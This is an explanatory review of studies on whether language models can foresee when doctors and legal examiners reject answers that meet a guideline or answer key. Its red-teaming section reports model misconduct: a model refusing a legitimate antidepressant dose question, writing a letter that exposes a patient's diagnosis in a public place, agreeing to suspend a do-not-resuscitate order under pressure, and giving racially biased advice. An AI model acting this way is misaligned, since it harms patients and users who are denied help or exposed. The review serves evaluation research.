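# Can language models predict where domain experts will reject their correct answers?

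## What it means for experts to reject a correct answer

Doctors, lawyers and engineers ask language models professional questions, and researchers often grade the answers against a fixed standard, such as a clinical guideline, a statute, an answer key or a set of automatic tests for code. Experts sometimes reject answers that meet the standard. A physician may decline advice that matches the guideline, and a lawyer may mark down a correct statement of the law. A model that could predict which of its correct answers experts would reject could flag those answers for review or write them differently.

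In an invented case, an 86-year-old woman takes one drug for high blood pressure, but her readings are still above the guideline's target. Her physician gives a language model her record and asks what to do next. The model recommends adding a second drug from the guideline's list. A grader using the guideline would mark this answer correct, but the physician rejects it because the patient is frail, gets dizzy when she stands up and has fallen twice since the winter. The physician is more worried about a broken hip this year than a stroke in five years.

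### The reference check and the expert's verdict

The grader in this case applies a reference check, the test that determines whether an answer counts as correct. The physician gives an expert verdict, a decision to accept or refuse the answer for use. Each judgment has two possible outcomes, so every answer falls into one of four cells of a table.

*Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to fill in such a table. The team put 90 questions about depression in old age to three chatbots in July 2026. Two psychiatrists, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, scored accuracy from 0 to 4 against a standard the team had written beforehand for each question. A third psychiatrist settled important disagreements. To be clinically acceptable, an answer had to score at least 3 for accuracy, be safe, avoid understating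 the urgency, and mention the warning signs and age-related factors that determine what to do. Of the 90 answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, 82 reached the accuracy threshold and 71 were acceptable.

| GPT-5.5 Instant, 90 answers | Acceptable to the psychiatrists | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the accuracy check | 71 | 11 |
| Failed the accuracy check | 0 | 8 |

The experts rejected the 11 answers in the upper right cell, although these had passed the check. The physician's refusal of the second blood-pressure drug belongs in that cell too. The cell below the 71 is zero because the scoring rule required acceptable answers to be accurate. Under other rules, experts can accept an answer that fails its check, for instance because the answer key is out of date. The same subtraction gives 13 rejections among 78 accurate answers for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15 among 69 for Seed2.0 Pro, so the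 share of accurate answers rejected rises from 13% to 22% as the models get weaker. The raters, who had also scored accuracy, rejected these answers under a written rule and were not deciding whether to act on the advice for a real patient.

### Why experts turn down answers that passed

An answer can be in that cell because it contains a hidden error, a mistake that the reference check missed and the expert found. If the model had named the right drug for the 86-year-old but written ten times the usual dose, a check that covers only the drug's name would pass the answer.

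Something like this happened in Kenya in 2024 with GPT-4o, a now outdated model. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of the model's responses to primary care clinicians. They judged 1,455 to be at least mostly in line with local guidelines, but found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Since only 14 responses fell short of that guideline standard, at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones met it. Nearly half of the 115 recommended an unsuitable medicine. About a third left out a critical diagnosis, which is more an omission than a false statement, so not all of the 101 are hidden errors in the strict sense.

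The answer about the 86-year-old, by contrast, is an unfit answer, meaning one that contains no false statement but that the expert still finds unusable because of an omission, its scope, its form or the patient's circumstances. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, call medical output a "contextual error" when it looks appropriate on the record but misses something about the patient or the setting. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in the case conferences where cancer specialists agree on treatment, lists "guideline over-adherence" among the recurrent faults, meaning advice that fits the guideline perfectly but ignores the patient's contraindications (reasons why a treatment would be unsafe for that person). In one study it covers, agreement was lower for patients aged 70 and over and for those in poor general condition.

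An answer can also be unfit because it leaves something out. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatologists rated advice on pregnancy and family planning for women with inflammatory rheumatic disease. Gemini's answers received a median score of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and adherence to guidelines, but 3.4 for completeness and relevance.

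Medical guidelines leave room for such refusals. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* describes guidelines as corridors for action that are not legally binding, and advises physicians to record their reasons when they depart from one. But physicians sometimes overlook a patient's circumstances, so they will also accept some unfit answers. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) sent actors posing as patients to physicians who did not know about the test. The physicians drew up error-free plans in 73% of the uncomplicated visits and in 22% of those where the patient's life circumstances mattered.

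Reviewer noise is variation in verdicts caused by the reviewer or the occasion rather than the answer. Given the same case, another doctor might have prescribed a different drug and booked a follow-up visit. Scores can vary widely even when reviewers have a written scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners scored the same answer to a Thai bar-exam question at 1, 7 and 8 points.

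All three causes appear in one small hospital study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) used the model to help choose between high-flow oxygen through the nose and ventilation without a breathing tube for intensive care patients. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases, which the team had chosen to be varied and demanding. They found that 19 recommendations followed the guidelines but agreed with only 13, so they rejected at least six that followed the guidelines. In three cases the model's explanation contained a clinically significant mistake. In others the model had missed a reason against ventilation, such as vomiting of blood or a confused patient. The reviewers also differed, accepting 17, 14 and 15 of the same 20 recommendations. The counts do not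 show how many rejections came from each cause.

An unfit answer is the only clear case of an expert rejecting a correct answer. If the answer has a hidden error, it was wrong and the check was too weak to detect the error. If the rejection is only noise, the answer may be good, and another reviewer would have accepted it. Which category an answer belongs to depends on the check. For example, if the guideline had a clause on patients who fall, the advice for the 86-year-old would fail the check.

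Forecasting a rejection requires something different for each cause. To predict a rejection over a hidden error, a model has to find the error, and it would then do better to correct it. To predict a rejection for unfitness, a model has to know the patient and how physicians weigh falls against strokes. Some of that knowledge may be unavailable. Lu and colleagues point out that many reasons against a breathing treatment show up only at the bedside and are not readily available in the electronic record. When the cause is noise, a forecaster can only state a probability. If three physicians in ten would refuse the second drug, the right forecast is 30%, and their disagreement limits the score any forecaster could reach, a limit called the noise ceiling.

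Experts can also reject a correct answer because they are mistaken about the standard. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines* examined patients whose treatment for diabetes or cardiovascular disease departed from the guideline. In 72% of those cases, a physician wrongly believed that the guideline did not recommend the drug. Such a belief is noise if only one reviewer holds it, but if much of a profession shares it, the rejection becomes predictable, and a good forecaster would have to predict it even though the answer was right.

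### How panels reach a verdict

Researchers can turn individual opinions into a verdict in several ways, and their choice changes what a forecaster has to predict. The simplest way is to have one expert rate each answer. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer, and often only one or two clinicians. Of the 26 studies of clinical uses, seven rated whether answers agreed with guidelines and only four rated whether they suited their context, so most would have had no explicit score for the problem with the 86-year-old's second drug.

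Larger panels need a rule for disagreement, such as a vote or a discussion. In *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, six urologists rated each answer separately, and when two ratings differed by more than two points, the whole panel conferred and decided by majority. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, the five raters discussed any gap of more than one point, and the researchers then took the median. Both procedures produce a single label but hide how divided the experts were. The method of combining ratings can also change the result. In the breathing-support study, the three physicians individually withheld full agreement from 3, 6 and 5 recommendations, but the combined verdict went against 7.

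Medicine has an older procedure that keeps the disagreement visible, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. The research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to find out which procedures doctors were overusing or underusing. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a treatment as appropriate when its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. The panel receives a review of the evidence and a list of narrowly described patients. For each description, every member rates the treatment from 1 (harm greatly outweighs benefit) to 9 (benefit greatly outweighs harm). Members first rate alone at home, then meet to discuss the ratings that differ, and then rate again individually.

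A final median rating of 1 to 3 counts as inappropriate, 4 to 6 as uncertain and 7 to 9 as appropriate. If the panel disagrees, the result counts as uncertain whatever the median. Nobody pushes the members towards consensus. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from what the manual calls "artifactual" disagreement, a form of reviewer noise that comes from fatigue or misunderstanding.

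Suppose nine physicians rate the second blood-pressure drug for patients over 85 with recent falls, and give it 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The median is 4, so the drug is rated uncertain for these patients, although the same panel might give it an 8 for a healthy 60-year-old. A vote to accept or refuse would not have distinguished doubtful from wrong. Researchers still use the scale to evaluate software. In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, five neurologists rated the advice attached to a digital memory test. Their pooled median was 7, which is in the "appropriate" band, but one neurologist's median was only 4.5.

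### Kappa, AUC and calibration

Kappa is one of three measures that studies of experts and forecasts rely on. It measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement. It is needed because two raters who approve of nearly everything will agree most of the time even without a shared standard.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) contains a convenient example. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades answers in place of a person, and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed that 61.2% of the answers were correct and that 27.1% were incorrect, which makes 88.3% agreement. The judge passed 62.1% of all answers and the humans passed 72.0%. Two raters passing answers at random at those rates would both say "correct" 44.7% of the time and both say "incorrect" 10.6% of the time, so chance alone yields 55.3%. Kappa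 is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

(0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

Agreement between specialists can be far lower. In *Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, two experts who rated guideline-based answers about kidney stones reached kappas of only 0.28 to 0.32 before they settled their differences.

AUC measures discrimination, the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen rejected answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model assigns risks of 80% and 40% to two answers that experts later reject, and 50%, 30% and 10% to three that they accept. The rejected answer has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a rejected and an accepted answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

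Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 answers a 20% risk of rejection and experts reject 20, the model is calibrated at that level; if they reject 40, it underestimates the risk. A forecaster can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. Experts rejected 11 of the 82 accurate answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, so a forecaster that gave each one a 13% risk would be calibrated overall but have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance at picking out the 11.

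### Three things a model might know

A model may be able to judge whether an answer is true, predict what a profession accepts, or identify its own habits, such as leaving out side effects or following guidelines too closely. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. In the invented case, a model could assign high probability to the second drug matching the guideline and still fail to predict that a physician would hesitate to give it to someone who keeps falling.

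Asking a model whether an answer is correct can be a poor way to learn whether the answer will serve its purpose. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. An explanation counted as useful if an exact check showed that changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. When the judges rated whether the stated reasons were true, their ratings distinguished useful explanations from the rest with an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.62. When they rated whether the changes would work, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.97, depending on the judge. Because usefulness was determined by computation, not by human experts, the result does not show that models can predict what professionals will accept.

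Predicting a rejection requires knowledge of what the profession accepts. A model can assess its finished answer like any other text, but predicting a rejection before writing also requires self-knowledge, because the model has to anticipate what it will say. For example, it would have to recognize both that physicians worry about falls and that its next answer is likely to overlook them. A model's answers are not always stable, however. When Xiao and colleagues asked each chatbot 30 of their questions a second time, the clinical advice stayed essentially the same in 90% of cases for GPT-5.5 Instant and 73% for Seed2.0 Pro.

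## Medicine: advice that matched the evidence but not the clinicians' judgment

Cancer treatment is a good place to look for correct answers that experts reject. Guidelines set out the treatment for each type and stage of tumour, and many hospitals take their patients' cases to a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists decide what to do and record their decision. Researchers can give a language model the same cases and look for those in which the model followed the guideline and the board chose something else.

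Such cases should be common, because physicians often depart from guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate medical AI, cites large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. Outdated training and gaps in knowledge probably explain some of the departures. But the paper also mentions a 2022 study in which physicians followed guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, so some departures may come from closer attention to the patient.

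### Two models and a sarcoma board

The most direct comparison is *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, a study of rare cancers of the stomach and intestine. A team at University Hospital Mannheim in Germany took 65 cases that its board had discussed between January 2024 and January 2025, and in February 2025 gave each one to OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models reason at length before they answer, though newer models have since overtaken them. The team also gave both models the full German guideline and told them to play several specialists in turn and report the specialists' consensus.

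Five clinicians rated how closely each recommendation agreed with the board's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. A score of 3 or less counted as divergence. Two senior surgeons then scored each divergent recommendation on the same scale for how well the model had understood the case and, separately, for how well its advice fitted the guideline.

| | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
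|---|---|---|
| Cases | 65 | 65 |
| Recommendations that diverged from the board | 15 | 30 |
| Divergent but fully in line with the guideline | 2 | 6 |
| Divergent, with no matching entry in the guideline | 2 | 0 |
| Median score for understanding the divergent cases | 5 | 4.25 |
| Median score for fit with the guideline | 3 | 3 |

Only eight of the 45 divergent recommendations fully matched the guideline. Nearly all the others fell short of it, so most of these disagreements were not rejections of a correct answer. The team accepted a score of 4 as agreement with the board but required a 5 for the guideline, and a looser rule might have raised the count of eight.

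The study also does not show how often the board went against advice that followed the guideline, because the surgeons did not check the 85 recommendations that agreed with the board. The share was 9% (8 of 93) if all 85 followed the guideline, and higher if some did not.

We can only infer that these eight cases were rejections, because the board never saw the models' advice and the raters compared two texts without deciding whether they would use either. The raters' scores were very consistent, but this shows only that they agreed on how similar the texts were. Another board might have chosen a different treatment, since an earlier comparison of 21 German-speaking sarcoma centres found considerable variation.

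The paper does not explain the eight cases individually. o1's median understanding score was 5, so misreading the case was probably not the usual cause for that model. The researchers suggest two general causes. Guidelines set a minimum standard and lag behind research, so a board may act on trial results that the guideline does not yet include. Boards also look at the scans, while the models had only written reports. Seeing the scans matters most when the specialists must decide whether a tumour has grown or whether a surgeon can remove it.

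### When the board leaves the guideline too

A later study used a newer model and checked both the model's and the tumour board's recommendations against the guideline. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) studied 30 patients who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer at a hospital in Brandenburg, Germany. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a structured summary of each case and the relevant guidelines, ran it three times on different days and took the majority recommendation. A surgical oncologist had written down what the German guideline required for each patient. A recommendation counted as concordant only if it matched both the main treatment and its details, such as the type of drug regimen.

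The model and the board each followed the guideline in 21 of the 30 cases. Both followed it in 17 cases, only the model in 4, only the board in 4, and neither in 5.

| 30 cases | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 |

The four cases in the upper right cell come closest to rejections of a correct answer, although here too the board had decided without seeing the model's advice. They make up 19% of the model's 21 recommendations that followed the guideline.

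The model and the board both departed from the guideline in five cases. If their departures were independent, the expected number would be 2.7, and five or more would occur by chance about one time in sixteen. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that they tend to depart on the same cases.

The model matched the reference in five of ten bowel cancer cases, compared with eight of ten for each of the other two cancers. Krollmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases themselves. After surgery for bowel cancer, the guideline sometimes allows either chemotherapy or watchful follow-up, and the choice depends on a combination of risk factors. When a guideline permits two courses, one surgeon's reading of it is a weak standard for judging the model, and some of the recorded departures may have been acceptable alternatives.

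The summaries also included little about the patients themselves, giving a score for general fitness but listing other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients. A board member who had met the patient could know about a weak heart or a difficult journey to the hospital that was missing from the summary the model received.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a South Korean board on 107 cases of liver, bile duct or pancreatic cancer. Each model chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, active surveillance and further tests. Reported agreement with the board was roughly 60% to 70%, but the researchers warn against treating the disagreements as errors. A board's decision also reflects local practice and the individual patient, so it is not the only right answer.

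The 60% to 70% agreement is less impressive given that the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. Always answering "chemotherapy" would have matched the board 72% of the time. On their first answers, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below that, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 73%. The scoring also exaggerated some disagreements. If a model proposed chemotherapy followed by surgery and the board wanted surgery at once, the researchers counted a mismatch, although both plans aimed to remove the tumour. The researchers did not compare the models' advice with a guideline, so it is unclear from the study how many mismatches involved correct answers.

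The missing facts can concern a whole health system. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, asked language models to predict which drugs specialists in Uganda had prescribed for children with epilepsy. The models had enough medical knowledge, but neurologists who read their reasoning traced the errors to Western prescribing habits that did not fit local practice. Predictions improved when the system wrote rules based on the prescriptions of 50 local patients, so a hospital could supply at least some of the missing information.

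### Too many next steps

Tumor boards tend to decide one or two things at a time, while models tend to write a full treatment plan. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave models patients' notes from before the meeting and asked them to predict what the board would recommend. Annotators counted the separate pieces of advice in samples from two American centres.

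| Average per patient | Board | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Regional cancer centre: recommendations | 1.8 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Regional cancer centre: immediate next steps | 1.3 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| University of Washington: recommendations | 1.9 | 3.3 and 5.1 |
| University of Washington: immediate next steps | 1.3 | 2.4 and 3.3 |

The models also leaned towards more aggressive treatment. In one case, the board asked only for a biopsy of a pelvic lesion, but Gemma, an open model from Google, recommended radiotherapy intended to destroy the tumour, continued immunotherapy and long-term monitoring with scans. In another, the board recommended radiotherapy after an operation, while the models suggested a new scan and then perhaps a second operation.

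This study had no guideline check either, so some of the extra advice may have been wrong. But an extra scan is often defensible, and an answer can propose one without saying anything false. Clinicians who reject such an answer are objecting to its scope, so it counts as unfit. Length causes a similar problem. In the Mannheim study, o1's recommendations averaged 1,359 characters, compared with 79 for the board's own records. The team warned that long texts could slow down a meeting that has only minutes for each patient.

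An expert can also reject a correct answer as premature. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician co-author reviewed 16 model responses to patients' messages without seeing the answer key. In one case, the model chose the option in the key, but the clinician thought it should not have chosen yet. This fully counts as an expert rejecting a correct answer, because the answer matched a reference and the expert read the response, but it is a single case.

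### Inappropriate responses without hallucinations

Tumour board studies measure how far a model's recommendation differs from the board's decision. In other studies, reviewers say directly what is wrong with an answer, and they object to much more than the choice of treatment.

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, recruited 80 clinicians, students and engineers to red-team ChatGPT, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. They wrote 376 prompts that a health worker might realistically use. The team ran each prompt on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access in late 2023, and on GPT-4o in September 2024. All four models are now outdated, and their failure rates don't show how often current systems fail.

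Medical students made the final judgments. Two read each response, and a third settled any disagreement. They judged 303 of the 1,504 responses inappropriate, or 20%, and found hallucinations in 156 of those. They recorded no hallucination in the other 147, nearly half.

The other grounds were possible harm to the patient (71 responses), disclosure of private information (31) and bias (101). A response could fall under several headings, so these counts overlap with the 156 and do not divide up the 147. Some of the examples contain little that a fact-checker could mark as false:

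- GPT-4 wrote a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, although the user planned to leave the letter in the lobby of the man's workplace.
- GPT-3.5, playing an oncologist, agreed to suspend an 89-year-old's order against resuscitation for one night because a relative demanded it.
- GPT-4 refused to give a dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman with depression and insomnia.
- In advice on counselling, models stressed empathy for white patients and documentation against lawsuits for black patients.

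Reviewers also complained about responses longer than the user had asked for, but the researchers discuss these under accuracy, so some may be among the 156.

The 147 responses can't be assumed correct, because the study had no answer key or guideline and judged accuracy by what a clinician would recommend. A reviewer's disapproval could therefore make a response inaccurate by definition. The study's headings also overlap. It defines a safety problem as an inaccuracy that would put the patient's health at risk, and its definition of bias covers inaccurate statements as well as stereotypes, so a response without a recorded hallucination could still contain a false claim. The students may also have missed errors, since the researchers found that faults were often subtle and slow to verify. A refusal contains no false statement, but only because it gives no answer. The 147 responses show that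 reviewers objected to many things besides made-up facts, but they can't be used to calculate how often experts reject correct answers.

### Thin answers and a condescending tone

Clinicians objected far less often in a study of ordinary questions. Doran (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.3 Responses to Patient-Oriented Questions on Scoliosis*, asked 51 physicians and physiotherapists to rate the model's answers to 20 common questions about curvature of the spine on a scale from 1 to 6. Only seven of the 1,020 ratings for overall appropriateness were 3 or lower, the range that counted as inappropriate. All 20 answers reached the panel's threshold, whereas an earlier study had found that 78.5% of ChatGPT-4.0's answers about scoliosis did.

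Doran cautions that the two studies used different questions and panels. The contrast with the red-teaming results is an even weaker measure of progress, because those participants were trying to provoke failures. Doran also did not check the answers against a reference, so the study shows that clinicians approved of the answers, but not that the answers matched a guideline.

The clinicians recorded 23 reasons for rating answers inappropriate, of which 12 were insufficient information and five were scientific inaccuracies. The question about the most suitable sport received two of the seven low ratings, more than any other question. Each prompt described the user only as having scoliosis, but advice on sport may depend on facts such as the patient's age and the size of the curve.

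Although the experts generally approved of the answers, only two of the 51 would show them to patients without a physician's control. Another 25 would do so partially, and 24 would not. A forecaster should almost always predict that these clinicians would rate an answer as appropriate, but would usually be wrong to predict that they would let it go straight to a patient.

Reviewers can object to an answer's tone even when they are satisfied with its content. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. The app used GPT-4o to give advice on sleep, exercise and mood, based on the user's entries and a trusted information site. Six cancer information specialists rated 50 answers, with two specialists rating each answer. The answers averaged 4.02 out of 5 for correctness and 3.73 for tone.

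The specialists also left 79 remarks. In about a quarter of them, they criticized the tone or language as condescending, too direct or unsympathetic, and some disliked the exclamation marks and commands. About half the remarks concerned clarity, and in 22 the specialists said the Dutch was too difficult for readers with basic skills. Nineteen app users, who each rated one answer, scored the tone higher than the specialists did, at 4.32. The specialists scored the advice but did not accept or refuse it, so their remarks are evidence of what experts dislike but cannot be counted as rejections.

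### Which objections the models could have foreseen

The table sorts the main objections by the three reasons for rejection. The rows on scans and on other illnesses are based on the researchers' explanations of why boards and models differed, because no board member recorded an objection to a model's answer.

| Study | Objection | Reason for rejection | Did the model have the deciding fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
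| Doran | Scientific inaccuracy | Possible hidden error | Yes, if it knew the medicine |
| Chang and colleagues | Letter that exposes a diagnosis | Unfit answer | Yes |
| Yim and colleagues | More steps than the board wanted | Unfit answer | Mostly |
| Doran | Too little information | Unfit answer | In part |
| Ng and colleagues | Difficult language | Unfit answer | In part |
| Ng and colleagues | Condescending tone | Unfit answer and reviewer noise | In part |
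| *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* | Findings visible only on scans | Unfit answer | No |
| Krollmann and colleagues | Illnesses missing from the summary | Unfit answer | No |
| Rajesh and colleagues | Drug choice foreign to local practice | Unfit answer | No |
| Jo and colleagues | Case on which the board itself was unsure | Reviewer noise | No |

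The table contains no confirmed hidden errors, mainly because most of these studies did not check answers against a reference. Two of the diary app's developers compared 66 of the model's claims about users' entries with the entries themselves and found that 21% did not fit. The specialists could not have objected to those mistakes because they had no access to the diaries. The model did have the entries, so it could in principle have found errors that the specialists could not. Its forecast of whether an answer is wrong would then differ from its forecast of whether an expert will reject it.

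The objections to privacy breaches are the most clearly foreseeable. The models in the red-teaming study answered no when users asked directly whether it was appropriate to leave health information in a public place, but when users asked for a letter to leave in a company lobby, the models wrote it without a warning. The prompt included the location, so the models had the information they needed to apply the same rule. Asking a model to review its finished letter might have led it to do so, though Chang and colleagues did not try this.

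Over-prescribing should also be predictable, because the models did it regularly. Anyone who knew that a board usually makes two recommendations could have flagged an answer with five as at risk of rejection without understanding the case. Yim and colleagues did not test whether the models could report how many recommendations boards usually make, or how many they usually make themselves.

The objections to language and tone may have been only partly predictable. The prompt for the diary app asked for empathy and brevity, but the researchers' summary of it mentions no reading level. A model might have predicted that an app for patients needs simple Dutch, but it could hardly have predicted which specialist would find the tone condescending, since the specialists' scores for tone agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

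The models could not have inferred a finding on a scan they were not given or an illness that nobody had written down. In the study by Yim and colleagues, one model received a single old report and proposed a plan for advanced prostate cancer, but the board wanted an endoscopy and a biopsy. A model can sometimes detect that information is missing, though, such as when it has only one report or when a summary lists no other illnesses for a patient in their seventies. It could then assign its answer a higher risk of rejection, even if it could not predict the specific objection.

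Jo and colleagues found some support for such forecasts. In 17 of their 107 cases, the first answers of all four models differed from the board's decision. None of these 17 patients was among the 31 whose tumours surgeons had judged impossible to remove. Disagreement of this kind was more likely when the cancer was in the pancreas, when it had returned or was already under treatment, and when the board's own consensus was weak. A case summary would normally include the tumour's site and whether it had returned, but the strength of the consensus became known only at the meeting. The analysis was exploratory and included only seven low-consensus cases, and the researchers did not test whether these factors would predict disagreement in new patients.

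## Law: right statements of law that lawyers still mark down

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers said they test each assertion for accuracy, then ask whether it is relevant and whether the answer omits anything critical. An accurate answer can therefore still lose marks. Written law exams are useful for studying this because examiners mark the reasoning as well as the conclusion and sometimes explain what they disliked.

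### What Japanese examiners objected to

Japan's national bar examination, which future judges, prosecutors and attorneys must pass, includes a writing test. One question describes a contract to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms and asks whether a claim for the price is legally justified. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 questions from the test to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, and to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

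Each model answered every question under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample answers from earlier examinations, and with both sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes. This produced 189 answers. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked the answers out of 100 and added optional comments to 104 of them.

| Complaint, as a share of answers with comments | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
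|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format, such as bullet-point fragments | 10 of 36 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 36 |
| Weak application of the law to the facts | 13 of 36 | 10 of 32 | 10 of 36 |
| Missing or incorrect statutes | not reported | 11 of 32 | 6 of 36 |

Complaints about format almost disappeared once the models had seen sample answers. The examiners dislike bullet points whatever the question, so a model can learn of this objection in advance. Complaints about weak application to the facts stayed near 30%, although good sample answers presumably show how to apply the law to a set of facts. The facts that decide the mushroom case are specific to it, so a sample answer about another dispute cannot show a model which of them it is about to overlook.

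The right statutes also differ from question to question, but somebody can look them up and supply them. When Choi and colleagues did so, the share of complaints about statutes fell by about half, but there were so few comments that the drop could be due to chance.

A general warning that examiners often complain of weak application gives only a base rate. To predict which answers would draw the complaint, a model would have to reread each answer and identify the facts left unused. Choi and colleagues did not ask the models for forecasts, so their study shows which faults sample answers can remove, but offers only indirect evidence of which objections a model could predict.

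The formatting that examiners complained about, such as bullet points, had little effect on the marks and did not cause good answers to fail. When the models had sample answers, the three models' average score rose only from 22.8 to 25.5, and nearly all of the gain came from Claude 3 Opus.

Most of the answers were poor. The overall average was 25.6, and in the real examination a score below 25 means instant failure. The experts put 162 of the 189 answers in the lowest of four grades. A law graduate who checked every reference to a statute or precedent found that 676 of 3,016 were false, including two thirds of the precedents. The study had no measure of whether an answer as a whole was correct apart from the examiners' own marks, so it cannot show how often they marked down a correct answer. Of the complaints in the table, only those about format are clearly unrelated to whether the law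 was right.

Each subject had only one examiner, so reviewer noise also can't be measured. Civil law answers averaged 9 points and constitutional law answers averaged 37, but the difference could come from either the subject or the examiner.

### A sound ruling with unsound reasons

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the official examination for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models answered 50 multiple-choice questions and then wrote a judgment in an invented case. Unlike human candidates, they could search statutes and past rulings. The official examining committee reviewed the results.

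Karp and colleagues report that the models averaged 72% for factual correctness and scored below 40% for legal reasoning accuracy. The 72% must be a fairly loose measure, because the committee gave the written judgments only 4 to 8 of the 30 points available for analysing the facts.

| Committee's marks for the written judgment | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (of 20) | 18 | 10 | 1 |
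| Use of legal provisions (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts (of 30) | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style (of 10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total (50 needed to pass) | 37 | 30 | 8 |

Many of the committee's objections concerned real errors, so an examiner who refused these judgments would not be rejecting correct answers. All three judgments named the wrong panel of adjudicators and misallocated the costs. The models cited articles that do not exist, or applied real ones to points they do not govern. The examiners said GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case".

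Claude's judgment comes closer. The committee found its ruling largely correct but its reasons contradictory and its citations often wrong. A reference check that covered only the outcome of the appeal might have passed it, and the bad citations would then count as hidden errors. This examination gives far more weight to the reasoning than to the result, although the parties to a real dispute care most about who wins. A model that predicted the examiners' assessment from its ruling alone would have overestimated it.

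A few objections were only about form. Claude left out the signatures and the place and date of issue, and GPT-4.1 used informal abbreviations in its heading. A model could check its text against a template for such faults before submitting it.

How the examiners judged GPT-4.1's judgment also depended on how closely they read it. At first glance it seemed valid even to them, and one remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A forecaster would therefore need to know whether a busy lawyer will skim the answer or an examiner will read it line by line. GPT-4o, which the team used as a second examiner, gave all three judgments between 85 and 90 points. The committee knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made it harsher, although its members maintained that the judgments were too weak for this to matter.

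### True statements without legal warrant

Some legal statements are true in general but wrong for the person who asked. *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit for appeals in civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a party is the United States or a federal agency, such as the department.

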